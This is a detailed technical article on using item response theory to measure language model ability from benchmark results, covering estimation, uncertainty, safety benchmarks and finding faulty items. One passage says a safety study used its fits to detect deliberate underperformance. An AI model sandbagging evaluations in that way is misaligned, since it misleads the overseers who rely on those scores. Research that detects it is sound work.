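# Item response theory as a measure of language model ability, and its use in estimating harm

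## What does item response theory measure?

Item response theory is a family of statistical models for tests. The models use a record of who answered which question correctly to infer how able each test-taker is and how hard and informative each question is, none of which can be observed directly. The theory comes from psychometrics, the field of psychological and educational measurement. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, list scoring test-takers, validating a test and linking two tests among its uses. In the past decade researchers have applied it to artificial intelligence. The test-takers are now language models, and the questions come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that developers use to compare their systems.

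### The response matrix

Item response theory starts with a response matrix, a table with one row for each language model and one column for each item. An item is a single benchmark question or task scored right or wrong. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) uses a matrix that covers 4,416 language models and 21,176 items from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. An invented matrix with five language models and six items is enough to show the problem. A 1 marks a correct answer, a 0 marks a wrong one, and a dash marks an item that the language model never took. Items 1 to 3 are easy and items 4 to 6 are hard.

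| Language model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Percent correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 83% |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – | – | 67% |
| E | – | – | – | 0 | 1 | 0 | 33% |

The last column shows the usual summary, percent correct, which counts each item equally. A and B have the same score, but A solved every easy item and no hard one, while B missed two easy items and solved two hard ones. This difference may reflect their abilities, or B may have been lucky, and percent correct can't show which. It also gives full weight to item 1, which every model that took it solved, and to item 6, which none solved, although neither item helps to tell these language models apart.

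The comparison between D and E is worse, because they took different items. D's percentage is twice E's, but A took all six items, so we can compare each of them with A. On the three easy items, A got three right and D got two. On the three hard items, A got none right and E got one. On this very thin evidence, E is the strongest of the three and D the weakest, the reverse of their order by percent correct.

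### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory handles such cases by putting test-takers and items on one scale. Latent ability, written θ (theta), is the unobserved quantity that the statistical model infers from a language model's answers. Each item has a difficulty, b, which is a position on the same scale. In the simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, difficulty is all that distinguishes one item from another, and the probability P of a correct answer is

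P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Only the gap between ability and difficulty matters. If the gap is zero, the chance is 50%, and it rises towards 100% as ability pulls ahead. The formula is simpler in terms of the logarithm of the odds:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

The unit of ability is the logit. A language model one logit above another has 2.7 times the odds of answering correctly on every item, because the item's difficulty, b, cancels when we subtract one model's equation from the other's.

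That cancellation makes D and E comparable. Suppose that earlier calibration (the estimation of item parameters from a set of language models) has put items 1 to 3 at a difficulty of −1.5 and items 4 to 6 at 1.5. D solved two of three, odds of 2 to 1, or 0.69 logits, so its estimated ability is −1.5 + 0.69 = −0.81. E solved one of three, or −0.69 logits, so its estimated ability is 1.5 − 0.69 = +0.81. A's is 0, between them. Three answers give very rough estimates, but the order now agrees with the comparison through A.

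Difficulty alone cannot separate a good hard item from a bad one. In 2016 Martínez-Plumed, Prudêncio and colleagues, in *Making Sense of Item Response Theory in Machine Learning*, described two items that only 10% of test-takers solve. On one, the successful 10% are the most competent. On the other, they are a scattering with no relation to competence. Both items are equally hard by a simple count, and only the first carries any information about who is strong. The two-parameter model therefore adds a discrimination, a, to each item's difficulty:

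P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Plotting the probability of success against θ gives an S-shaped curve for each item, called its item characteristic curve. Changing b shifts the curve left or right without changing its shape. A larger a makes the curve steeper, and its slope is a/4 where ability equals difficulty. For example, if an item has a = 1.5 and b = 1, a language model at θ = 0 has log-odds of success of 1.5 × (0 − 1) = −1.5, which is an 18% chance. The chance is 50% at θ = 1 and 82% at θ = 2.

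Many benchmarks are multiple-choice, and there even a hopeless test-taker gets some items right. The three-parameter model allows for this with a floor, c, known as the guessing parameter:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Truong and Koyejo would expect c to be about 0.25 for random guessing among four options. Because the curve now rises from c instead of from 0, its slope at θ = b falls to a(1 − c)/4. The chance of success there is halfway between c and 100%, so difficulty no longer marks the 50% point. The table gives the chance of success on an item with b = 1 under each formula.

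| θ | One-parameter | Two-parameter (a = 1.5) | Three-parameter (a = 1.5, c = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12% | 5% | 29% |
| 0 | 27% | 18% | 39% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 63% |
| 2 | 73% | 82% | 86% |
| 3 | 88% | 95% | 96% |

Some researchers also add a ceiling below 100%, for items that even the most able language model may miss. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fits both a floor and a ceiling, giving each item four parameters.

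Papers can use different units for discrimination, so anyone comparing values across papers should check the formula. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, multiply a by 1.702, a traditional constant that brings the logistic curve close to an older curve based on the normal distribution. Their formula produces the same family of curves as the one above, but it gives a language model at θ = 0 a 7% chance on an item with a = 1.5 and b = 1, compared with 18% under the formula above.

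Discrimination can break the tie between A and B. Under the Rasch model both have an ability of 0, because only the number of correct answers counts when test-takers took the same items. If the difficulties stay the same but the hard items have a discrimination of 1.5 and the easy ones 0.5, the most likely ability is about 0.1 for A and 1.5 for B. Swapping the two discriminations reverses the order, with A at about −0.1 and B at about −1.5. In the two-parameter model, a correct answer counts in proportion to the item's discrimination, and difficulty affects the comparison only when the test-takers took different items. Informal descriptions of the method often wrongly suggest that solving hard items earns more credit in itself.

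Psychometricians disagree about whether the model should include discrimination. According to Truong and Koyejo, followers of Rasch hold that items with different slopes do not measure the same thing, and that a test builder should discard items that do not fit. Their opponents reply that nearly all real tests contain such items, and that discarding them loses information. The later textbook chapter *Models* describes the dispute in terms of units. In the Rasch model, the gap between two language models is the same number of logits on every item. In the two-parameter model, each item multiplies the gap by its own discrimination, so the data do not supply a common unit and the analyst has to fix one by convention, typically by setting the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. The two-parameter model seems the more sensible default for existing benchmarks, which nobody built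 to Rasch's specification, but distances along its scale depend more heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Under either model the zero point is arbitrary, as it is for temperature in degrees Celsius, so it makes no sense to call one language model twice as able as another.

### What the formulas assume

All of these formulas assume that a single ability, θ, accounts for everything about a language model that makes it likely to answer correctly. If one model is strong in mathematics and weak in coding, and another is the reverse, no single θ can describe both. Sijtsma and Junker (2006), in *Item Response Theory*, call this assumption unidimensionality. They also list a weaker assumption, monotonicity, which requires only that more ability never lowers the chance of a correct answer.

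The formulas also assume that a language model's answers are independent of one another once its ability, θ, is given. Across a group of language models, the answers to any two decent items will still be correlated, because strong test-takers tend to get both right. The assumption is that θ explains all of that correlation, so once θ is known, learning that a language model solved item 7 should not help predict its answer to item 8. Several questions about the same reading passage can break this assumption, as *Models* notes, because they share a context that θ does not capture. The assumption makes the probability of a whole row of answers equal to the product of the probabilities for the single items, and the fitting methods start from that product.

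Finally, an item's parameters, such as its difficulty, have to be the same for every test-taker. If one language model was trained on the question, the item will be easier for that model than for an equally able one that wasn't, and the estimate of its ability will be too high. Language models can break each of these assumptions, sometimes in ways that human examinees do not.

It has also never been clear what an 18% chance means for a person, because someone who has seen an item once cannot answer it again as if for the first time. *Models* points out that a language model sampling its output at random can answer the same item many times, so its success rate estimates the probability directly. Some language models run on settings that return nearly the same answer each time. For those, the probability makes sense only across items, meaning that the language model should solve about 18 of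 a hundred items with these parameters.

### Origins and first uses in AI

The idea of locating a response on a scale goes back at least to 1927, when the psychologist L. L. Thurstone modelled the probability that a person prefers one thing to another as a function of the distance between the two on an underlying dimension. Frederic Lord applied similar mathematics to test questions in 1952. His curve already had difficulty and discrimination parameters, and as Sijtsma and Junker show, it is essentially Thurstone's model with a person and an item in place of the two things compared. Lord used the normal distribution, whereas later versions use the logistic function. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the one-parameter model in 1960. Because the formula had appeared before, Truong and Koyejo see Rasch's main contribution as the principle that a comparison between two people should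 not depend on which items they happened to take. Allan Birnbaum worked out the theory of the logistic models with more parameters, which reached a wide readership through a 1968 textbook by Lord and Melvin Novick. Large testing programmes adopted the methods mostly from the 1980s, when software and computers were capable enough.

Researchers applied the theory to machine learning much later. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues treated 128 classifiers, programs that sort data points into categories, as the test-takers and the data points as the items, and fitted a three-parameter curve to each item. To test whether the parameters meant the same thing as in education, they added seven artificial classifiers, including one that was always right, one that was always wrong and three that guessed. Adding these made the parameters harder to interpret, an early sign that a method designed for people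 would need some care when applied to programs.

*Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (Lalor, Wu and Yu, 2016) brought the method to language processing, using people's answers for calibration. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Nearly 1,000 crowd workers labelled each of two sets of 90 sentence pairs, one easier and one harder, and 124 of the 180 pairs fit the model well enough to be kept. Workers with the same number of correct answers often differed in estimated ability, and some with more correct answers had a lower estimated ability than others with fewer.

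Lalor and colleagues then scored a neural network on the resulting scales. On contradictions, its accuracy fell from 88% in the easier set to 79% in the harder one, while its estimated ability (θ) rose from 1.5 to 1.8. On the easier set of entailments (pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first), the network was right 96.5% of the time, but its estimated ability was −0.13, slightly below that of the average crowd worker, because those items were easy for everybody. The accuracies and abilities are not exactly comparable, since the accuracies cover all the pairs with a given label and the abilities cover only the pairs kept in the scales. The results still show that a percentage means little without knowledge of the items.

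Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, applied item response theory to the public leaderboard for SQuAD 2.0, a benchmark of questions about short texts. Their response matrix covered 161 systems and 11,873 items. They drew separate samples of items, ranked the systems on each and checked how well the rankings agreed. Rankings by estimated ability agreed better than rankings by accuracy at every sample size, with the largest advantage in small samples, though the paper describes the overall gain in reliability as modest. Researchers now use the same approach for large language models. For example, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, calibrated the two-parameter model on 102 language models, separately for each of six benchmarks. They then used the item parameters to score language models that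 were not included in the calibration.

### What kind of quantity θ is

In item response theory, "ability" means something narrower than the word suggests. Takayama and Shimizu define it as a latent measure of performance within a specified benchmark domain and evaluation protocol, and they warn against treating it as a general measure of intelligence or reasoning. The protocol is as important to this definition as the domain. When they combined two leaderboards' records for MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering dozens of academic subjects, estimated ability shifted systematically between the two evaluation protocols. An ability estimate therefore applies to a language model under a particular method of prompting it, extracting its answers and marking them.

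An ability estimate, θ, is also relative to the group used to calibrate the scale. Lalor and colleagues explain that, by the usual convention, an ability of 1.2 means 1.2 standard deviations above that group's average. A mediocre language model would therefore get a high θ on a scale calibrated with weak ones. A value of θ is almost meaningless unless the items and the calibration group are reported with it.

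A good statistical fit also doesn't prove that θ is the ability the benchmark is named after. *Models* gives the example of a coding benchmark whose problems come from the public web. The answers might fit a one-dimensional scale perfectly, but that scale might measure how much of the web each language model has memorised. A test is valid if it measures what its makers intend, and showing this takes evidence from outside the response matrix, whether the score is θ or percent correct.

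The choice of scale affects estimates of the harm that AI might do. A risk model for AI-assisted cyberattacks, for instance, might multiply three harm parameters: the number of attacks per year, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the damage per success. Analysts can't observe these values for a newly released language model, so they make each one depend on a conditioning variable that they can measure, such as a score on a set of hacking tasks. If the tasks are all equally difficult and follow the Rasch model, a rise from 50% to 60% correct is a gain of 0.4 logits in θ, and a rise from 85% to 95% is a gain of 1.2. An analyst who assumes that the probability of a successful attack increases linearly with percent correct will estimate the same increase in that probability for both rises, while one who assumes that it increases linearly with θ will estimate an increase three times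 as large for the second.

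## How are ability and item parameters estimated, and how certain are they?

The abilities of language models A to E in the small example were calculated from item difficulties and discriminations that had already been estimated. An analyst usually has only the response matrix and must estimate the abilities and the item parameters from it together.

### The likelihood and its two indeterminacies

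Let x be 1 if a language model solved an item and 0 if it didn't, and let P be the chance of success that the two-parameter model gives for that pair. The likelihood, L, is the probability that a particular set of abilities and item parameters would produce exactly the answers in the matrix:

L = product over all answers of P^x × (1 − P)^(1 − x)

A correct answer contributes P to the product and a wrong one contributes 1 − P. If the parameters imply an 80% chance on an item that the language model solved and a 30% chance on one that it missed, those two answers contribute 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Items that a language model never took contribute nothing, so an incomplete matrix is no obstacle. Software works with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

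ln L = sum over all answers of [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)]

Fitting the model means finding the parameter values that maximise this sum. Machine learning researchers often minimise its negative, which they call a loss, and get the same values.

No amount of data can settle all the parameters, because P depends only on a(θ − b). Take an item with a = 1.5 and b = 1, and a language model at θ = 0, so that a(θ − b) = −1.5. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty gives 1.5 × (10 − 11), which is still −1.5. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination gives 0.75 × (0 − 2), again −1.5. In general, for any number m and any positive s, the replacements

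θ* = (θ − m)/s,  b* = (b − m)/s,  a* = s × a

leave every probability, and therefore the likelihood, unchanged. The analyst has to remove the freedom to shift and the freedom to rescale by imposing two constraints, usually the familiar mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1 for ability. In some of their simulations Takayama and Shimizu constrained averages of the item parameters instead. The Rasch model needs only one constraint, since fixing every discrimination at 1 already rules out rescaling. There is also a mirror image to exclude, because reversing the sign of every ability, difficulty and discrimination changes nothing either. Requiring discriminations to be zero or positive takes care of that.

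### Joint maximum likelihood

The most direct method treats every ability and every item parameter as an unknown number and looks for the combination with the highest likelihood. Software usually does this by alternating:

1. Choose rough starting values, for example the log-odds of each language model's percent correct as its ability.
2. Hold the abilities fixed and fit each item's curve to the answers it received.
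3. Hold the items fixed and find each language model's most likely ability.
4. Shift and rescale the results to satisfy the constraints, and go back to step 2 until the numbers stop changing.

Steps 2 and 3 are each easy to solve, but solving them together is harder, because discrimination multiplies ability and the likelihood can have more than one peak. Takayama and Shimizu, who use a procedure of this kind, warn that convergence doesn't prove the algorithm has found the highest peak.

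Joint estimation also has a bias that psychometricians have known about for decades, which arises because each new test-taker adds another unknown ability to estimate. In the Rasch model with only two items, the method estimates the gap between their difficulties at twice its true size, however many people take the test. The model treats abilities and difficulties symmetrically, so the estimated ability gap between two language models would also be twice its true size, even with unlimited items. With 100 language models, the inflation is about 1%.

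### Marginal maximum likelihood and the EM algorithm

Marginal maximum likelihood avoids estimating abilities during calibration. It assumes that they follow some distribution, nearly always the standard normal, and averages the likelihood of each language model's row of answers over that distribution:

L(row) = ∫ [product over items of P(θ)^x × (1 − P(θ))^(1 − x)] φ(θ) dθ

Here φ is the standard normal density. Its mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1 also remove both indeterminacies. Only the item parameters are still unknown, but the integral has no simple formula. The usual solution is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which R. Darrell Bock and Murray Aitkin adapted to item response theory in 1981. The algorithm replaces the continuous range of abilities with a grid of points, each weighted by the normal curve, and then repeats two steps.

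In the expectation step, the algorithm uses the current item parameters to calculate the probability of each grid point for each language model. Suppose the grid has only three points, −1, 0 and 1, with weights of 25%, 50% and 25%, and a language model has solved two items, both with a = 1 and b = 0. The chance of solving both is 7% at −1, 25% at 0 and 53% at 1. Multiplying these chances by the weights and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives 7%, 45% and 48%. This language model therefore counts as 0.07 of a test-taker at −1, 0.45 at 0 and 0.48 at 1. Adding up these fractions over all the language models gives the expected number of test-takers at each point, and the expected number of them who solved each item.

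In the maximisation step, the algorithm fits each item's curve to those expected counts. The new curves change the probabilities in the next expectation step, and the two steps repeat until the item parameters settle. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the grid with random draws of ability because its model has a second hidden trait for each language model, which makes the integral harder to compute.

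The choice of estimation method depends on the assumed shape of the ability distribution. Language models come in families and generations, so their abilities may form clusters instead of a bell curve. *Multidimensional Item Response Theory under General Latent Distributions* (2026) compares two established estimators with a new one designed for non-normal distributions. In its simulations, all three recovered item parameters about equally well when abilities were normally distributed, and the new one did clearly better when abilities followed a mixture of normal distributions or a heavy-tailed distribution.

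### Bayesian fitting

A Bayesian analyst gives every unknown a prior distribution, which states how plausible each value is before seeing the data. Multiplying the priors by the likelihood gives the posterior distribution, which describes the uncertainty that remains. The most thorough way to compute it is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws thousands of complete sets of abilities and item parameters in proportion to their posterior probability. The spread of the draws shows the uncertainty about any quantity, including the gap between two language models, and accounts for uncertainty about the items. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, consider this method useful but computationally demanding.

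Two substitutes require less computation. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution that approximates the posterior, and posterior-mode estimation reports only the most probable values. The choice of method can matter a good deal. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted item response models to the results of about 100 language models on translated versions of two benchmarks. They used variational inference for the one-parameter model but posterior modes for the models with more parameters, where they found that the variational fit followed the prior more than the data.

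### Scoring a new language model

Once calibration is complete, scoring a new language model involves a single unknown. With the item parameters held fixed, the most likely θ is the one that satisfies

sum of a × x = sum of a × P(θ)

The left side is the language model's score with each correct answer weighted by the item's discrimination, and the right side is the weighted score that a language model of ability θ would get on average. The right side rises with θ, so there is exactly one solution, unless the language model got everything right or everything wrong. In those cases the most likely ability is positive or negative infinity, respectively.

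A standard normal prior on ability keeps the estimate finite, and many researchers, including Xu and colleagues, score with the posterior mode for this reason. The equation then becomes Σ a × (x − P(θ)) = θ. For a perfect score on 100 items with a = 1 and b = 0, the solution is θ = 3.36. The answers alone set no upper limit on θ, so the prior determines how high the estimate goes.

Truong and colleagues tested whether fixed item parameters make results on different items comparable. They left one language model out of the calibration, then scored it on 50 hard and 50 easy subsets of a benchmark, each with 100 questions. The ability estimates stayed around the value for the full benchmark, while average scores changed with the difficulty of the subset. They also scored language models on 50 questions and predicted the answers to another 50, measuring how often a solved question had received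 a higher predicted chance of being solved than an unsolved one. The result was 78% for the Rasch model and 50% for the average score. This difference is less informative than it looks, because the average score assigns the same chance to every question, which guarantees a result of 50%.

### Thousands of items, a few hundred language models

Psychometricians developed these methods for exams with thousands of candidates and perhaps a hundred questions, whereas language model data have few models and many questions. In simulations, Takayama and Shimizu found that the error in item parameters shrinks with the square root of the number of models, and the error in abilities with the square root of the number of items. With so few models, a long benchmark can therefore measure abilities well but leave each item's discrimination very uncertain. Asking the same models again reduces noise in their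 answers but doesn't increase the number of test-takers.

Discrimination is the hardest item parameter to estimate from a small number of language models. If four models have abilities of −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1, and only the upper two solve an item, the item divides them perfectly. With b = 0, the likelihood of these four answers is 0.21 if a = 1, 0.84 if a = 5 and 0.9999 if a = 20. It keeps rising as a increases and the curve approaches a vertical step, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of a is infinite. With thousands of items and few language models, some items will split the models perfectly or almost perfectly by chance. Difficulty has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate for items that every language model solves or none does, and analysts usually drop these items.

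*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is a clear example of the problem. The researchers collected answers from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items, of which 5,067 remained after cleaning. Five of the benchmarks consist of harmful requests. The other three test whether a language model refuses harmless requests that look harmful, how it handles health questions in which context matters, and whether it answers truthfully. Each language model answered each item once, at zero temperature, a setting meant to minimise randomness. Each benchmark's own scoring method then marked the answer as desired or not. The researchers fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately. In this study, θ therefore measures how consistently a language model gives the desired answer, which for most items is a refusal. The researchers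 also used the fits to build short tests, look for common factors and detect deliberate underperformance.

To test how reliable the discrimination estimates were, they randomly split the language models into two halves and fitted each half separately. They then took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and measured how much of that discrimination remained in the second. Averaged over ten random splits, the items kept only 28% of it on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, both of which test refusals of harmful requests. Adding a log-normal prior on discrimination and a normal prior on each item's intercept (−ab in the notation used here) raised these shares to 68% and 76%.

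The prior gives extreme values low probability density. In the example with four language models, raising the discrimination parameter a from 5 to 20 adds only 0.17 to the log-likelihood. Under a log-normal prior with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, the same change would lower the log prior density by about 14, so the estimate settles at a moderate value.

Some of the loss in the split-half test comes from selection. Picking the 25 highest estimates out of several hundred favours items whose discrimination was overestimated in the first half, and such errors are large at this sample size. Even if the abilities were known exactly, an item of average difficulty with a true discrimination of 1 would have a standard error of about 0.27 in a group of 96 language models. Higher retention with priors does not by itself show that the estimates are better, because a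 prior pulls them all towards a common value. An extremely strong prior would produce nearly 100% retention while erasing every real difference between items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their priors left most of the estimates unchanged, which suggests that this pull is not the main reason for the improvement. The test supports using priors, but even with them, the items with the highest estimates lose about a quarter to a third of their apparent discrimination.

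It is unclear whether data of this size can support a separate discrimination for each item. A likelihood-ratio test rejected equal discriminations on all eight safety benchmarks, but the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters more heavily, favoured the one-parameter model on seven of them. The researchers attributed this to the size of the penalty and kept the two-parameter model, noting that fitted discriminations varied about tenfold within each benchmark. The case for that model is weaker than it sounds, because noise alone can spread out the estimates and the usual reference distribution for a likelihood-ratio test assumes many more test-takers than parameters. Using data from 172 language models, Truong and colleagues found that the two- and three-parameter models did no better than the Rasch model, probably because there were too few test-takers. Overall,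 the evidence favours using the two-parameter model with priors where discrimination matters, as in choosing items, and the Rasch model to check any conclusion about ability.

The number of language models can also overstate the amount of independent evidence. Alibaba's Qwen family supplied 36 of the 192 models in the safety study, and models that share a base model or training data tend to make the same mistakes. The formulas for the standard errors of item parameters treat all the models as independent.

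Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of the estimation methods in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six benchmarks and simulated response matrices under 18,000 conditions. They then compared marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and a neural estimator like Zhou and colleagues', which has separate networks for abilities and item parameters. The classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable ones ran, but could give unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few language models or their abilities were far from normally distributed.

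Analysts can run a smaller version of this check on their own data. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) describes the procedure for language models that grade students' answers. The researchers simulated new matrices from their fitted model, refitted the model to each one and compared the recovered parameters with the originals. Good recovery shows that the matrix is large enough to fit the model, but it can't show that the model is right, because the simulated data follow the model's assumptions.

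### Newer ways to calibrate

Ordinary calibration needs answers from many language models for each new question. Amortized calibration, which Truong and colleagues proposed in 2025, instead predicts a question's difficulty from its text. A language model converts the question and a short description of its dataset into a list of 4,096 numbers, and a linear formula turns the list into a difficulty. The EM algorithm adjusts the weights in that formula, which all the questions share, instead of a separate difficulty for each question.

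Across 22 datasets with 217,268 questions, difficulties predicted from the questions' text fitted the answers about as well as difficulties from ordinary calibration did, on both training and test data. An analyst can therefore estimate a new question's difficulty before any language model has answered it. But the prediction uses only the text, so it can't reflect anything that changes the difficulty without changing the wording, such as a mistake in the answer key or a leak of the question into a language model's training data.

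Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) addressed computing time in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*. They treat the table of log-odds as the product of a column of abilities and a row of discriminations, plus an intercept for each item. At each step, their algorithm replaces the loss with a quadratic function that equals it at the current estimate and lies above it everywhere else. Minimising this function is a least-squares problem and never increases the true loss. The algorithm updates the discriminations, which it keeps at zero or above, then the intercepts, then the abilities.

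On six benchmarks with 2,211 language models and between 541 and 12,032 items, Qu and colleagues' method ran 41 to 86 times faster than the next fastest method. A standard EM package failed to converge on four of the six. Their method treats abilities as fixed unknowns, so it is a fast form of joint maximum likelihood and has the same weaknesses. The proof that it converges assumes that the estimates stay within bounds, but an item that splits the language models perfectly would violate this assumption unless the analyst imposes a limit. Qu and colleagues have not yet derived error bounds for the parameters, so the method is better suited to ranking language models than to providing inputs for a risk model, which requires the uncertainty in each ability estimate.

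In a multiple-choice test scored right or wrong, a language model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.55 and one that gives it 0.95 both get a 1. In November 2026 Takayama and Shimizu proposed using the probability itself as a fractional response. It replaces x in the log-likelihood, and the same fit can include language models for which only right and wrong answers are available. In their simulations, adding 50 language models with fractional responses to 100 with binary ones improved the estimates of the item parameters slightly more than adding another 100 with binary ones did. But adding binary responses to a group with fractional responses at first made the item estimates worse, because the method gives the noisier binary responses the same weight as the fractional ones.

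*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain from a related method. In simulations, calibration was reliable with 30 to 60 times fewer language models than binary answers need. But the simulated probabilities differed from the two-parameter curve by only about 0.01. Real answers will not follow the curve so closely, so the gain in practice is likely to be smaller.

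Fractional responses also measure something slightly different from binary ones. A language model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.55 on every item scores 55% by mean probability but 100% by accuracy. Takayama and Shimizu found that, for the 22 language models on both MMLU leaderboards, binary answers tended to give higher ability estimates than probabilities did. The difference in what is measured seems to explain much of this shift, since the two leaderboards' accuracies moved much closer together when they converted the probabilities to binary answers by taking the most likely option. Analysts also can't use option probabilities for many of the strongest systems, which either hide them or reason at length before answering. For those systems, an analyst could run each item many times and use the success rate, but this would be much more expensive.

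### From item information to a standard error

How precisely a test measures ability depends on how sharply the log-likelihood peaks. For one answer in the two-parameter model, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to θ is a(x − P). The slope changes with θ only through P, and P itself rises at the rate aP(1 − P), so the curvature is −a²P(1 − P). Reversing the sign gives the item information:

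I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

Information adds up across items, and the standard error of θ is approximately one divided by the square root of the total. An item provides the most information when the language model has an even chance of solving it, and very little when success or failure is nearly certain. Doubling an item's discrimination quadruples its information at even odds. Guessing reduces information; when a = 1, for example, a 25% chance of guessing correctly lowers it from 0.25 to 0.15 at θ = b.

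The table describes a test of 100 items that all have a = 1 and the same difficulty. It shows what happens as language models' ability rises above that difficulty.

| Ability above item difficulty (logits) | Expected percent correct | Standard error of percent correct | Standard error of θ | Chance of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0 points | 0.20 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 2.1 points | 0.47 | 0.8% |
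| 5 | 99.3% | 0.8 points | 1.23 | 51% |

The two standard errors move in opposite directions, although they come from the same answers. Near the top of the scale, a small error in percent correct becomes a large error in ability. One more correct answer raises the estimate of θ by 0.04 logits near 50%, but by 0.70 when the score goes from 98 to 99 correct. In the last row, the standard error of 1.23 understates the uncertainty, because about half of language models with that ability would get a perfect score, which gives no finite estimate of θ without a prior. With the standard normal prior, a perfect score gives an estimate of 3.36 when the items' difficulty is 0, well below the true value of 5.

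The standard error of 0.8 points is the right one for predicting how often the language model will solve more items of exactly this kind, and it is reassuringly small. But estimates of harm usually concern tasks harder than the test, and percent correct on an easy test doesn't show how uncertain predictions about those tasks are. On tasks 5 logits more difficult than these items, this language model has an estimated 50% chance of success, but the range within one standard error of θ runs from 23% to 77%.

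Using harder items would fix this. A hundred items whose difficulty matches the language model's ability would bring the standard error back to 0.20, while it would take about 3,760 of the easy items to reach the same precision.

### What the standard error leaves out

The calculation treats the item parameters as exactly known. Takayama and Shimizu make the same simplification when they compare the 22 language models, and they note that the resulting errors in ability apply only to a given set of calibrated items. Ignoring the uncertainty in the item parameters may matter little on a long test of ordinary items. If 100 language models were used for calibration, the difficulty of an average item with a = 1 would have a standard error of roughly 0.22. If those errors are independent, they contribute only about 0.02 to the error in an ability estimate from 100 equally informative items.

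Error in the item parameters affects a short test of hand-picked items much more, since information depends on the square of discrimination. The split-half result on AdvBench suggests that, even with priors, the true discriminations of the top 25 items are 68% of the fitted ones. If so, the real standard error near the items' difficulty is almost one and a half times the reported one. If the true discriminations are only 28% of the fitted ones, it is more than three and a half times as large. To include this uncertainty, an analyst can score the language model with many posterior draws of the item parameters, or repeat the calibration on resampled groups of language models.

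A language model's answers can also vary between runs, and the formula covers only part of this second source of error. P(1 − P) allows for independent random variation on each item, but a single run can't show how much the result would change in another. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected answers again from the same services, the marks changed on a median of 2.8% of items for a benchmark scored by a classifier. The median was 25% for TruthfulQA, where the mark depends on whether a similarity score passes a threshold. Some changes also affect many answers at once, for instance when a provider alters the system behind an unchanged model name, and the formula doesn't account for these. Extra runs help to measure such variation, but ten runs of 100 items don't give 1,000 independent responses. If the model gives nearly the same answers each time, treating them as independent makes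 the standard error about three times too small.

The prompt, the tools and the limits on output can matter more than either. Truong and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that their statistical model omits the sampling settings, the worked examples in the prompt and whether the language model reasons step by step. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues capped every answer at 1,024 tokens (word fragments), so their ability estimates apply to language models under that cap. An analyst can estimate this source of error by testing the same language model under several reasonable setups. If its ability varied between setups with a standard deviation of 0.3, the total error for a setup chosen at random would be √(0.20² + 0.30²), or 0.36 logits, even on a test that matched its ability perfectly, and adding items would reduce only the 0.20.

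## What have the fitted models shown about benchmark questions?

Researchers have used fitted item response models to find faulty and redundant benchmark questions. Dropping the redundant ones mostly saves money. Finding the faulty ones matters to anyone who relies on a score, because a wrong answer key penalises the language models that give the right answer.

### Wrong answer keys and faulty grading

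On a sound item, strong language models succeed more often than weak ones. If the pattern runs the other way, the item's discrimination is negative, and a wrong answer key is a likely reason. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, derive a closely related test. Suppose that the chance of success on every item rises with ability, and that answers are independent once ability is given. Then the covariance between any two items across language models cannot be negative:

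Cov(x₁, x₂) = Cov(P₁(θ), P₂(θ)) ≥ 0

If the probability of a correct answer to each item rises with the same θ, the items should correlate positively. An item that correlates negatively with the rest of its benchmark therefore breaks one of the assumptions. It may be faulty, or it may depend on another ability. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) gives the example of a question about age stereotypes that also requires a language model to keep track of who is who in a story.

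Truong and colleagues applied the test to nine benchmarks, using results from 40 to 91 language models on each. They ranked items by their average correlation with all the others and had people review the 50 most suspicious items per benchmark. The reviewers included medical professionals for the medical questions and a native speaker for a Thai exam. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of the flagged items had real flaws.

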